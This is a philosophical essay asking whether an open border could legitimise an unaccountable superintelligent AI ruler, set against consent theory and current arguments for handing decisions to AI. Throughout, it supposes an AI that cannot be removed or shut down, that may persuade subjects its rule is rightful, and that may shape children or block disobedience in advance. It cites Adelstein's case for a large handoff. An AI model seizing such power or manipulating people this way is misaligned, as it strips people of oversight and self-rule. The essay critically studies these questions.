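# Can the Freedom to Leave Make Rule by a Benevolent Superintelligence Legitimate?

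## The question and the terms it depends on

Political legitimacy is the moral right to govern. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what could give a government that right. One answer is that people who could emigrate but choose to stay have, in some sense, accepted their government. Philosophers developed this answer for kings and parliaments, but some writers now propose that AI systems should take over the most important public decisions. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, might govern people kindly and well and leave them free to emigrate, yet give them no way to remove it or hold it to account. Whether the freedom to leave would give it a right to rule those who stay depends partly on moral argument and partly on facts about what happens when people can leave.

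### The standing example

Suppose a superintelligent AI system rules a territory of ten million people, making and enforcing all the binding decisions there. It sets taxes, settles lawsuits, directs the police and decides where hospitals go. Its decisions serve the residents' interests. They live longer and more safely than they would under any human government they could realistically have, and the system does not lie to them or favour some over others. But no election can replace it, no court will hear a suit against it, and nobody can shut it down. The border is open to anyone who wants to leave, and the system does not punish the families of those who go.

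Such a ruler might respond very well to complaints. If residents wrote to it about a badly placed bus depot, it might move the depot the same week. Those residents would be using voice, which means trying to change a ruler's conduct by complaint, vote, suit or protest instead of leaving. But the ruler would not be accountable to them. An accountable ruler has to answer to the governed, who can impose consequences on it or remove it. These residents can do neither, and their letters work because the system chooses to act on them.

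The question leaves open how the system came to power. A founding vote would strengthen its claim to rule the people who voted, but it would raise a separate puzzle about how they could bind their grandchildren. Anyone who bases the system's right to rule on the freedom to leave wants that right to cover the grandchildren too.

Much depends on what lies across the border, so the example has three variants. In the human-governed variant, ordinary states with ordinary faults surround the territory, and a person who leaves becomes an immigrant in one of them. In the single-ruler variant, the same system governs everywhere else. In the ungoverned variant, nobody governs the land outside, so someone who leaves may find space and neighbours there but no police, courts or hospitals.

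### What a right to govern is

Obedience does not establish a right to govern. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for a fact about belief: a regime is legitimate when the people living under it think it has authority. This notion is useful to social scientists because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought such belief makes a social order more stable than habit or self-interest does. Philosophers mostly distinguish the belief that a government has a right to rule from the right itself. They call a government that people generally obey a de facto authority, whether or not it has the right it claims. Universal approval in the standing example would therefore not settle whether the superintelligence had a right to rule. Such approval would also be weaker evidence than usual, because a system far more intelligent than people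 could probably persuade them that its rule was rightful even if it wasn't.

Suppose the ruler bans wood fires in a smoky valley, and one resident thinks the ban is mistaken. The ruler can make her comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three kinds of moral standing that a government might have towards her. The weakest is a liberty to rule, which means the government does no wrong by issuing and enforcing the ban, though she may have no duty to obey and may do no wrong by hiding her stove. The second is a power to impose duties, so that the ban gives her a new duty to put out her fire. The third, which is what legitimacy means here, is a full right to rule. It includes that liberty and that power, and adds a claim against the subjects, who then owe the government their compliance.

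The bare liberty falls far short of the full right. A passer-by who takes the car keys from a drunk stranger does nothing wrong, but gains no right to tax him. A superintelligent ruler might likewise act permissibly when it stops murders and prevents famines, without having any right to decide how much of everyone's income goes to a new railway. Some philosophers require less than the full right for legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, Allen Buchanan counts a body as legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power, and thinks that full political authority requires further conditions. Arthur Applbaum holds that a legitimate authority can change what its subjects must do, but that being subject to new duties in this way differs from having a duty to obey. On a definition like Buchanan's, the ruler in the standing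 example would have to meet fewer conditions to be legitimate, and its legitimacy would depend less on the open border.

Expertise is also easy to mistake for authority. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while a government's directive is supposed to be a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority reports that most theorists think a legitimate directive binds because of its source, not its content. Under a superintelligent ruler, expertise and authority would be hard to tell apart in daily life, since the ruler would usually be right about woodsmoke. A resident who puts out her fire because the system has convinced her is taking expert advice. The right to govern matters when she remains unconvinced, or when a decision divides burdens between people and no amount of knowledge can settle who should bear them.

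Philosophers disagree about whether to distinguish a state's legitimacy from its good results. Philip Pettit does. He calls a state just if its social order promotes freedom from domination for all its citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a just state can lack legitimacy. By domination he means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices when one does not control that power. A. John Simmons makes a similar distinction for a different reason. He thinks a state is justified if having one is morally better than having none. But a person has moral duties to everybody, including foreigners, so he thinks the merits of states in general cannot explain why this particular state may command her, and only her actual consent could.

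John Rawls, by contrast, thought that just institutions are necessarily legitimate, though he allowed that unjust ones may be legitimate too. His view doesn't show that a kind and competent ruler can do without an open border, because he thought justice requires equal political liberties, and the residents of the territory have none. For Simmons, the good hospitals don't make the ruler legitimate without consent, and staying when one could have left is the obvious candidate for that consent.

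### Ways of leaving

A right of exit is the freedom of a governed person to leave a ruler's jurisdiction and stop being subject to the ruler's decisions. People might try to do this by emigrating, by seceding (taking the land with them and setting up a new government on it), or by opting out in place, which means staying in their homes but no longer owing the ruler taxes or obedience.

Emigration is the mildest challenge to a ruler's authority. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* discusses Buchanan's account, on which people who claim a right to emigrate dispute only the state's authority to control exit, not its authority over the citizens who remain. People who secede try to escape the state's authority without leaving its existing territory, so they also contest its claim to the land.

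The running example allows only emigration. A ruler could have reason to refuse other forms of exit, since the air in the valley stays clean only if every household puts out its fire. But emigration is also the form of exit that is hardest on the person, because she loses the house, job and friends she would keep if she could opt out in place. Buchanan's point is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive the ruler's right to rule from the open border. If a woman's leaving does not challenge the ruler's authority over her neighbours, it is hard to see how her freedom to leave could establish that authority. Any support the open border gives the ruler's claim must come through the position of each person who stays.

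In the single-ruler variant, emigration is not exit at all. The leaver crosses a border and finds the same system making the decisions.

Rules can permit an exit that few people could use, even when there is somewhere else to go. Formal exit is exit that the rules permit, however hard it is in practice. Effective exit is exit that an ordinary person could make to an acceptable destination with bearable hardship. Sigal Ben-Porath, a philosopher of education who writes about cultural groups within liberal democracies, draws a related distinction between the right to leave one's group and the surrounding society's commitment to enabling people to leave.

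Whether exit is effective depends on the exit cost and the outside option. The exit cost is everything a person loses by leaving: the fare, the house she has to sell cheaply, her ties, and any fall in her quality of life. The outside option is the life she could have afterwards. In the human-governed variant, a young programmer with savings and cousins abroad may well have effective exit. Under the same border law, a retired man on dialysis who can get treatment only in the territory's hospitals has only formal exit. In the ungoverned variant, hardly anyone has more than formal exit.

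Good government can make it harder to leave. The better the system runs the territory, the more people lose by leaving, even if the ruler builds no wall and has no wish to keep them.

How much exit is enough may also depend on what it is meant to achieve. Someone who treats continued residence as tacit consent, which is consent shown by conduct rather than words, has to assume that every resident could really have left. If the hope is only that the threat of departures will keep a ruler attentive, it might be enough that a few thousand people could go.

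### Proposals to hand decisions to AI

No superintelligence governs a territory, but people are already arguing about whether something of the kind should happen, and they call it a "handoff". *Handoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument takes place, defines the term as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, of decision-making, or both. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished the two in March 2026. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. They hand off decisions when they stop really scrutinizing what the systems decide. A company would hand off trust alone if it let AI systems run its computer networks, where they could do great damage, while its managers went on making every important decision themselves.

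In the running example, people have handed off both trust and decisions. The arrangement is also the most extreme possible on two other dimensions listed on LessWrong, scope and reversibility, because the system makes every binding decision in the territory and the residents cannot take power back. A resident who emigrates escapes the system's decisions but still has to trust it not to use its power beyond the border.

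*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2026) makes the most direct argument for a large handoff of decisions. It proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He expects that such systems could be more virtuous than people, much better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. He says that before any handoff, people should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and should have seen them do well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. The systems should also have stable preferences and be willing to change their values for good reasons.

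Adelstein considers the objection that people should oppose even a benevolent dictator, and so perhaps should oppose rule by AI even if it came about without coercion. He replies that digital minds, AI systems whose welfare matters morally, may come to outnumber humans enormously, and permanent human control would then disenfranchise far more beings than handing control to AI would. He adds that humans could keep the solar system for themselves while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos. He also argues that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. He notes that few people object to children being unable to vote, and that morality does not seem to require giving people who know nothing about cancer a democratic say in which treatments to develop.

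The last of these replies depends on the view that good results are enough to make rule legitimate. The reserved solar system is closer to an exit, since it would give people somewhere to live outside the superintelligence's rule. Adelstein also compares handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others. The comparison fits the initial transfer of power but not what follows, because voters can dismiss a representative at the next election. Adelstein would prefer an early handoff to be reversible, but the standing example rules that out.

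A handoff could begin without anything that looks like a dictatorship. Forethought's introduction to an interview with Adelstein mentions elected AI representatives ("President Claude"), political rights for digital minds, and a gradual loss of human power. An AI president who faced re-election would be accountable in the same way as a human one. But if digital minds could vote and came to vastly outnumber humans, a human majority could no longer vote anyone out of office on its own, even though humans kept their votes. Constitutional steps would then have put humans close to the position of the ten million residents.

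On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took a nearly opposite position in *People must remain in control of the future*. Their core belief was that AI should maximise human empowerment and ensure that people stay in control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control. They want every leading AI company to make the same commitment. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before they passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies complied.

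Their objection also applies to well-meaning systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, with the aims people intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." A person could share this worry because they fear that an uncontrollable system will eventually go wrong, or because they think people lose something when they stop governing themselves, even if nothing ever goes wrong. In the standing example, the ruler is stipulated never to go wrong, so only the loss of self-government can count against it.

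Altman and Brockman are also concerned with humanity's control over its future, which people can only have collectively. Emigration returns control to one person or family at a time, which a defender of handoff might think is enough. Someone who shares Altman and Brockman's view could accept that every unhappy resident was free to leave and still object that the ten million had lost the power to decide what their society would become.

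### What arguments, cases and measurements can contribute

Jürgen Habermas, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on legitimacy, complained that general theories of justification remain "peculiarly abstract" beside the actual history of rule, while history on its own supplies no standard. Assessing the freedom to leave requires both theory and history. Philosophical argument can establish what exit would have to be like to create a right to rule, and can expose a bad inference from staying to consenting, but it cannot establish how many people have anywhere to go. Historical cases show who managed to leave when leaving required great sacrifice and how rulers responded, though in every case much else was happening at the same time. Measurements can estimate how much leaving affects rulers and the people who stay behind. Neither cases nor measurements could prove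 that a ruler has a moral right to rule, but either could refute a factual assumption behind an argument for that right, such as that discontented people will go if the law lets them. The evidence also comes from human rulers, who have generally needed their subjects for taxes, labour or soldiers and so had something to lose when they left. A superintelligent ruler might need nobody, in which case exit would not restrain it in the ways that depended on human rulers needing people.

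## Whether staying amounts to consent

The simplest case for the system that rules the ten million is that everyone who stays has agreed to its rule. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An adult who freely consents to a ruler's authority gives that ruler a right to govern her.
2. An adult who is free to leave a ruler's territory, and stays, consents to the ruler's authority.
3. Every adult in the territory is free to leave.
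4. The ruler therefore has a right to govern every adult who stays.

This argument doesn't depend on elections or courts, so if it works, a ruler nobody can remove may still have a right to rule. It would also cover the grandchildren of the people who first accepted the system, because each generation would consent for itself by staying after it grew up.

The phrase "free to leave" is ambiguous. If it means formal exit, the third step is true, because the open border gives that to every adult. But if leaving would kill a person, her staying reveals little about her attitude to the ruler, so the second step is plausible only for people with effective exit. Philosophers have argued about how good the exit has to be, and about whether staying would amount to consent even if the exit were very good.

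### From Athens to Locke

*The Speech of the Laws*, a passage in Plato's *Crito*, gives an early version of the argument. An Athenian court has sentenced Socrates to death, and his friend Crito wants him to escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens objecting. They say that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city is run may take his goods and move to a colony or another city. If he stays, he enters an "implied contract" to do as they command. Socrates stayed, so they argue that he would break this contract by escaping.

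The Laws cite more than Socrates' residence in Athens as evidence that he agreed to obey them. He hardly ever left the city, even to see the games, and he raised his children there. At his trial he could have proposed exile as his penalty but said he preferred death. All this suggests that he liked the city. Nobody could infer the same about a man who needs dialysis just because he stays. The Laws also say that a citizen may either obey a command or convince them that it is wrong. Residents in the standing example can also try to convince their ruler, but they have no share in making its decisions.

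Athenian citizenship required more than residence. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, notes that a young Athenian had to apply for enrolment at 17 and, if he succeeded, gained a share in lawmaking and the right to bring a case to court.

The Laws also claim obedience on grounds other than consent. They compare themselves to parents and tell Socrates that he is their child and slave, and so not their equal. John Locke rejected that sort of authority over adults. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that only consent creates a political society. Dietrich (2014) explains in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* that Locke let parents rule their children without consent because children cannot yet guide themselves. Once they can, somebody else's better judgement no longer justifies power over them.

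Locke's distinction can be used to answer Adelstein, who defended rule by AI partly by pointing out that few people object that children can't vote. Dietrich adds that maturity is a threshold. Some adults run their lives much better than others, but anyone above the threshold may make her own decisions, including foolish ones. A superintelligence might exceed its adult subjects by as much as they exceed toddlers. On this account it would still have no parental authority over them, because they can direct their own lives.

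Few people ever sign or swear anything to their government, so Locke needed a less formal kind of consent, which Dietrich explains. In section 119 of the treatise, Locke holds that anyone who possesses or enjoys part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do, and he thinks a person's "very being" there is enough. In section 120, he holds that a society's founders put their land under its government for good, so whoever later buys or inherits the land also accepts the government. According to section 121, people who consent expressly are bound permanently, but those who consent tacitly can end their obligation by leaving.

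Locke would have been reluctant to support the superintelligence's rule. He thought that people who form a society give up their power to its majority, and in the report's running example no majority decides anything. He also thought it better to live with no government than under one with unlimited powers. Later readers have doubted whether what he called tacit consent is consent at all. The political theorist Hannah Pitkin, whom Klosko quotes, asked why anyone should go through the whole social contract argument if everybody turns out to be "automatically obligated".

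### The peasant and the passenger

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought that hardly any government had it, since most had begun in conquest or usurpation. He made two objections to the suggestion that people consent by staying.

The first is that someone can consent by staying only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people born under a settled government think they owe it allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as a choice that they would deny having made.

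The other objection is that some people have no free choice to leave their country, such as a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while he slept. His staying aboard doesn't show that he freely consents to the captain's rule, because he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

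Hume's point is that whatever authority the ship's master has does not come from the passenger's consent. This holds even if the master is kind and an excellent sailor, and even though the passenger may have every reason to obey him in a storm. A defender of the superintelligence could accept this and base its right to rule on its competence instead, but then the freedom to leave would not help justify its rule.

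Hume also considered a prince who forbids his subjects to leave, for the sensible purpose of keeping the country populated. If their allegiance came from their freedom to go, the prince would forfeit all of it. Hume thought that conclusion plainly wrong. Many modern readers would be less sure, and a consent theorist can accept that a government that forbids people to leave loses its claim to their allegiance.

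Hume thought the truest tacit consent by residence came from a foreigner who moves to a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Immigrants to the superintelligence's territory would be in the same position, so the argument from residence is strongest for people who arrived as adults. But after a generation or two, most of the ten million would have been born there.

### Knowledge and choice

Silence sometimes expresses consent. Suppose the secretary of a housing co-operative writes that roof repairs will go ahead unless a member objects by Friday, and objecting takes one email. A member who reads the letter and does nothing has agreed to the repairs. Klosko, who recommends Simmons's account of tacit consent and the difficulty of giving it, stresses that such consent, like consent in words, must be given knowingly and voluntarily.

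People under existing governments usually don't know that living somewhere counts as accepting its government, because nobody tells them. The superintelligence could quickly inform everyone. Dietrich suggests that a state could either formally ask its citizens whether they accept membership or announce that it will treat continued residence as approval.

But announcing that staying will count as consent isn't enough to make it so. Suppose a man tells his neighbours that anyone still living on the street in June will have agreed to mow his lawn. They know what he will infer, and they could move, but they owe him nothing because he has no standing to make them choose between moving and mowing. The co-operative's secretary does have standing, under rules that the members accepted when they joined. A ruler who treats residence as consent therefore needs a prior claim to set the terms on which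 people live in the territory, and deriving that claim from their residence would be circular. Locke's answer was that the founders had placed the land under the government permanently. A defender of the ruler would have to show that something similar happened and explain why the founders' decision binds anyone else's use of the land.

Residents would also know less than Hume's foreigner about what they were accepting, because the system sometimes decides for reasons no human can follow. But people can knowingly accept open-ended authority, as they do when they enlist in an army, and residents could judge the system by its long record of good decisions. If the system had some rightful claim to the territory, it could probably meet the condition of knowledge.

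It is harder to show that staying is voluntary. Klosko, citing Simmons, points out that people who are legally free to leave may lose money and careers if they go, and cannot take with them their attachments to home, family, neighbourhood and culture. Another country must also be willing to admit them. In the human-governed variant, the young programmer might well be staying by choice, but the man on dialysis is not. In the ungoverned variant, almost everyone is in the passenger's position. In the single-ruler variant, people who move remain under the system's rule, so nobody can accept its authority by staying.

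Even in the most favourable variant, then, the ruler would have a right to govern the young, healthy and mobile, but not many of the sick, old and poor, who depend most on its hospitals and police. A consent theorist can accept that result, but it falls well short of a right to rule all ten million people.

### Widening the exits

Dietrich accepts much of what Hume observed but denies that it refutes Locke. If hardly any state meets the consent requirement, the requirement may still be correct and hardly any state legitimate. He also argues that Hume has nothing to replace the requirement with. Hume explains why government serves people's interests, but a person may have excellent reasons to sign a contract and still owe nothing until she signs it. People also disagree about whether a government serves their interests, and some care little for safety and possessions. On this view, the residents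 in the standing example would not be obliged to obey just because they live long lives.

Dietrich would keep the requirement as strong as it is and give people more ways to opt out. A legitimate state would let them emigrate and let groups secede. It would also let those who want no state live without one, either in a parallel society on its territory or in an area it set aside for them. The scheme partly resembles Robert Nozick's vision of many communities that people may freely join and leave. The standing example fails by this standard because it allows only emigration.

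Dietrich tests his proposal with the case of a socialist who wants to found a socialist republic but finds nobody who will join him. The man could emigrate, try to live without a state, or move to a vegan republic that some ecologists have just founded. He dislikes all of these more than the existing state, so he stays. Dietrich thinks the socialist tacitly consents to the state's authority, because the only option he lacks would require forcing other people into his project.

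This seems too quick. The socialist may have no complaint about the options, and he evidently prefers the present state to the others, but preferring a state to the alternatives is different from agreeing to be bound by it. A woman can prefer living beside a noisy pub to moving house and still not have agreed to the noise. If the state had told the socialist in advance how it would interpret his staying, his preference would be closer to agreement, provided that the state was entitled to demand an answer.

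Dietrich cites the philosopher Harry Beran for the idea of setting land aside. Beran's *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987) presents what Klosko calls a reformist theory. Reformists propose changing institutions so that people can consent, rather than arguing that most people already have. The most obvious reform is to require everyone, at about 18, to consent or leave. Beran added the options of secession, for minorities concentrated in one place, and emigration to a dissenters' territory.

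Beran expected the objection that such a choice forces consent out of anyone who can't bear to leave. He answered with two cases, which Klosko restates. In one, a patient who will die without treatment promises to follow a hospital's rules, although he dislikes them and had no part in making them. In the other, a woman falsely accused of murder hires an expensive lawyer because she would otherwise be convicted. Both are bound by what they agreed to, even though the alternative was terrible. Beran concluded that the great hardship of emigrating need not invalidate consent either.

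Klosko agrees about the patient and the accused woman but denies that the state's demand is like their cases. The hospital did not make the patient ill. If its agent had infected him with a virus that only that hospital could cure, and he had signed over half his income for life to get the cure, the promise would be void. For Klosko, consent is coerced when the party receiving the promise created the predicament in order to extract it. A state that tells an 18-year-old to consent or leave has done this, because until then she was living at home without having to choose.

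The superintelligence did not cause the dialysis patient's kidney failure, so if he promises to follow the rules of its clinic, his promise binds him. But agreeing to a clinic's rules is far narrower than accepting a government's authority over taxes, police and lawsuits. If the system told him to accept all of that or leave, it would be threatening him with the loss of his home and his treatment to get his agreement. By Klosko's test, that agreement would not bind him.

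By the same test, a high standard of living does not coerce anyone. The system runs good hospitals for the residents' benefit, and the programmer who stays because of them is under no threat. Good government gives residents more to lose by leaving, but this is therefore less of an obstacle to consent than an order to choose.

Klosko quickly dismisses the dissenters' territory. Beran says little about what life there would be like, and anyone who went would still lose what emigrants lose and also bear the stigma of living among dissenters. A superintelligence might be able to make such a place comfortable. But if it provided clinics and kept out bandits, the dissenters would depend on the ruler whose authority they had refused.

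People might instead be allowed to refuse and stay. Michael Walzer, a political theorist, suggested treating those who refuse like resident aliens, with no vote and only limited military duties. Klosko doubts that losing the vote would persuade many people to take on the burdens of citizenship, since about half of eligible Americans weren't voting in presidential elections when he wrote. A harsher scheme would also shut refusers out of public services, and the harshest would deny them police protection. Klosko thinks this last threat might get nearly everyone to consent, but that it would fail because a government that won't protect people has to let them protect themselves, and no government can allow private armed groups to form on its territory.

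The schemes that let refusers stay have a more basic problem. Walzer still expects refusers to obey the law, pay taxes and help repel an invasion. Klosko points out that if people owe these duties after expressly refusing to consent, the duties must come from something other than consent. Suppose a woman in the smoky valley tells the superintelligence every morning that she does not accept its authority. If her neighbours think she must still put out her fire, they are relying on some other reason, such as fairness to them or her duty not to fill their lungs with smoke.

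### Exit as one contribution among several

In *Exit Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Francis (2017) makes a more modest claim than the one in the four-step argument. Francis asks what rights of exit contribute to the legitimacy of a legal order and gives two accounts of why that contribution matters.

On his "thin" account, exit rights make consent more genuine, easier to ascertain, and more closely tied to particular acts and relationships of government. If the superintelligence announced a new tax and a resident who could easily have moved away stayed and paid it, that would be better evidence that she accepted the tax than the same behavior in a country with a closed border. But her consent might not be genuine enough to bind her, so the thin account still needs an answer to the problems of knowledge and choice.

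On the "thick" account, exit rights realise what Francis calls political autonomy. This suggests that an open border could matter even if nobody's staying counted as consent, because being able to choose which government to live under gives people some control over their political lives. The account suits the standing example better, since it does not treat a resident's silence as a promise. It does not settle how much choosing a government is worth to someone who will have no influence over whichever one she picks. And if political autonomy requires effective exit, the man on dialysis has little of it, so his case is a problem for this account as well as for consent.

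Francis answers four objections to his view and concludes that none convincingly undermines this source of legitimacy. He also concludes that legal orders of all kinds can learn from each objection how to strengthen it. He could be right even if the superintelligence has no right to rule, since something can add to a ruler's legitimacy without being enough to establish it.

He thinks exit is particularly important for international institutions, which often lack the democratic and traditional support that national governments have. The superintelligence lacks democratic support too, but it differs from these institutions in what people lose by leaving. When a country withdraws from an international organisation, its people keep their homes, neighbours and hospitals, whereas in the standing example each resident has to withdraw alone and leave those behind.

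### Take it or leave it

Leaving a digital platform may be the closest existing parallel to leaving an AI ruler. Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that social media, search engines and AI assistants already govern their users in some respects, because they set and enforce the norms for how people deal with one another. Defenders of the platforms reply that dissatisfied users can switch. Lazar gives three arguments against treating that freedom as a source of authority.

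Lazar begins with the effects of other people's choices. When enough other people accept an arrangement, a person may have to live with it even if she refuses. Her acceptance then shows only that she would rather have its meagre benefits than live with it and get nothing. Economists have measured something like this trap in an experiment on leaving social media. Lazar adds that some goods, such as a healthy environment for public information, belong to a group, and that individuals' private decisions are the wrong way to authorise anyone to manage them.

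How far this applies to the superintelligence depends on conditions outside its territory. Someone who moves to a well-run country beyond the system's influence changes her situation, whatever her old neighbours do. Leaving would change much less if most of her customers, friends and relatives had moved into the territory, or if the system's decisions shaped prices and news everywhere else. The point about shared goods holds in either case. The valley's residents share its clean air, and one household's departure gives those who remain no say over it.

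Lazar also argues that staying confers authority only if the person had a reasonable alternative. A choice between two awful regimes gives neither a right to rule. He thinks a reasonable alternative would itself have to pursue justified ends by proper procedures and have authority to govern. That authority then needs its own explanation, and if the explanation is again that people could leave, the same question arises about the country they could leave for.

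Oddly, this means that if two superintelligences governed equally well, one surrounded by decent democracies and the other by dictatorships, only the first could claim authority from its open border. It would owe that authority to its neighbours' work in governing themselves properly. Lazar similarly complains that an irresponsible platform could claim authority over its users merely because a responsible competitor exists. And if the neighbouring democracies were impressed by the first superintelligence and handed themselves over to it, it would lose its claim to authority over its original subjects.

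The last argument would apply even if the alternatives were excellent and moving were easy. A ruler can get tacit consent by telling people to take its terms or leave them. Lazar thinks this is hardly how equals should treat each other, and it gives the governed no part in deciding the terms on which they live together. The freedom to leave addresses a worry about interference with individuals, but not hierarchy or the loss of collective self-rule.

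People accept take-it-or-leave-it terms from restaurants every day without feeling demeaned, so the argument against such terms in government depends on government being different. Lazar says the difference is that a ruler decides disputes between people, shapes the power they have over one another, and enforces its view of right and wrong where they disagree. A defender of the superintelligence could reply that if leaving were easy enough, being governed would be more like eating at a restaurant. That reply is less persuasive when leaving means moving to a new country, and it won't persuade anyone who values having a part in governing as well as avoiding bad government. People who care only about individual liberty have less reason to accept the argument against such terms.

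Lazar would look for authority in opportunities to resist. He thinks that if people can oppose a ruler, through elections and by other means, without great personal sacrifice, and they choose not to, their restraint implies some endorsement. Like the argument from exit, this infers approval from an option that people didn't take. But unlike someone who leaves, a person who resists can keep her home, and if she succeeds, she changes the terms of rule for everybody. She also treats those terms as something she and her neighbours are entitled to change.

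The superintelligence offers little of this, however carefully it reads protest letters. It might even govern by making disobedience impossible, which Lazar calls pre-emptive governance. If no stove in the valley would light on a smoky day, people would comply with the ban without choosing to, so their compliance would not be evidence that they accepted it.

### What consent could bind people to

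Suppose the programmer faces none of these difficulties. She understands the system's powers, has a good job waiting abroad, and declares without pressure that she accepts its authority. We would still have to say what the ruler may then require of her.

Rawls thought that nobody can acquire an obligation to autocratic and arbitrary government, even by consenting to it, so on his view consent to the superintelligence's rule may create no obligation. Van der Vossen (2021), in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*, disagrees, and follows Simmons in comparing institutions with people. Someone who promises to meet a villain for lunch ought to turn up, and a person can just as freely bind herself to an unjust institution. On this view, the programmer's consent could still be valid even if the superintelligence is unjust because it gives its subjects no political rights.

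The philosopher Chaim Gans defended Rawls's conclusion by stressing that political authority is open-ended. A promise to have lunch with a villain covers only the lunch, while consent to a government lets it decide later what people have consented to do, and an unjust government may abuse that power. Van der Vossen replies that even open-ended consent has limits. If a man promises to help a friend repair a car, he has to pass the wrench when asked, but he doesn't have to buy an expensive new part.

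Simmons thinks that consent to an unjust government creates an obligation, which the injustice of its commands may outweigh. Van der Vossen finds this too generous to governments. He imagines a president who imposes a tax of one dollar a head to enrich himself. The wrong to each taxpayer is tiny, so if consent creates an obligation to pay, that wrong will hardly outweigh it, and everyone would be obliged to help finance a large theft. His other example is a bank robber who promises half the loot to an accomplice and then keeps it all. If the robber later decides to do the right thing, he need not weigh the accomplice's claim against the bank's. The accomplice has no claim, because the robber had no right to give the money away.

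Van der Vossen concludes from the robbery that nobody can transfer a right she lacks. Consent theorists hold that a government gets its authority from rights that its subjects transfer to it. No subject has a right to commit injustice, so none can give a government the right to command it. A volunteer who joins a fire brigade that also films its members kicking cats must obey orders to save houses, but he has no obligation to kick a cat, even if he knew about the videos when he joined. The limit applies only to acts that are wrong all things considered. Consent can still bind people to obey a somewhat unfair law if obeying it is justified because they could not otherwise live together in peace.

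The programmer's consent could therefore oblige her to pay her taxes and put out her fire, but not to help the system imprison an innocent man. It also could not give the system any right over the man on dialysis, for the same reason that a client who hires a financial manager cannot authorise him to invest her neighbour's savings.

Van der Vossen also believes that consent may not bind people to laws a government has made illegitimately, even when the laws demand nothing wrong. He leaves his reasons for elsewhere. If lawmaking by an unaccountable ruler is illegitimate in that sense, the programmer might not owe obedience even to the ban on wood fires. A defender of the ruler would answer that its lawmaking is legitimate because the programmer gave informed consent to how it makes laws.

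If the programmer came to think that one of the system's orders was unjust, no court could hear her case, and the system's moral judgement would usually be better than hers. She would still have no obligation to obey an unjust order, but she would have to judge for herself whether it was unjust, even though a far better reasoner disagreed with her.

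## Societies founded on the freedom to leave

Few of the ten million residents have anywhere good to go, so staying in the territory shows little about what most of them accept. Some liberal philosophers have described societies in which people would have plenty of places to go and the freedom to leave would serve many of the purposes that elections and bills of rights serve elsewhere. They disagree about how many of those purposes it can serve on its own.

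### Nozick's imagined worlds

The best-known scheme is Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", which fills the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Earlier in the book, Nozick argues that the only morally permissible state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. He then argues that this state would also be the best setting for utopian experiments.

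Nozick asks the reader to imagine a world they would like to live in, including its inhabitants. Each inhabitant may stay or imagine another world and move there, and the people in that world may do the same. He calls a world an "association" if everyone may leave it in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some people may not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather join and that they think would last.

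A stable association could not have an exploitative monarch. His subjects would be better off in the same world without him, so they would imagine that world and move there. More generally, if the members of any group, large or small, would each do better in an association of only themselves, they will leave, so a stable association contains no such group. A related idea in game theory is the core, the set of divisions of goods that no coalition could improve on by breaking away.

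Nozick then works out what a person could expect to receive from an association. Its members admit her only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to have her. If one association offers her less than she is worth to it, a rival that values her equally can offer a little more. People can imagine any number of rivals, so offers rise until she receives the full value she adds, which economists call her marginal contribution. She may gain even more, because living among other people can benefit her greatly without taking anything from them. Members can adopt another rule, such as equal shares, if they all prefer it.

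A kind superintelligence would do better in this model than the monarch, because residents would lose by getting rid of it. But they could also imagine the same territory, with the same hospitals, under a ruler they could dismiss. If some of them preferred that world and thought it would last, they would leave for it, and the territory in the standing example would be unstable. The territory's open border, however, only lets them choose among countries that already exist.

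The model needs one more rule, which matters a great deal if the ruler is a superintelligence. Without it, you could imagine people who want above all to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids the imaginer to describe people so that, by logic or by causal laws he knows, they will most want to live in his world. A system that ran the schools and understood psychology far better than people do could break this rule in practice. If it raised children who could not want to live anywhere else, nobody could infer anything from their staying, even if the border were always open.

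### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick lists four ways in which real life differs from the model. Nobody can create the neighbours they want. Communities get in one another's way and quarrel. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving.

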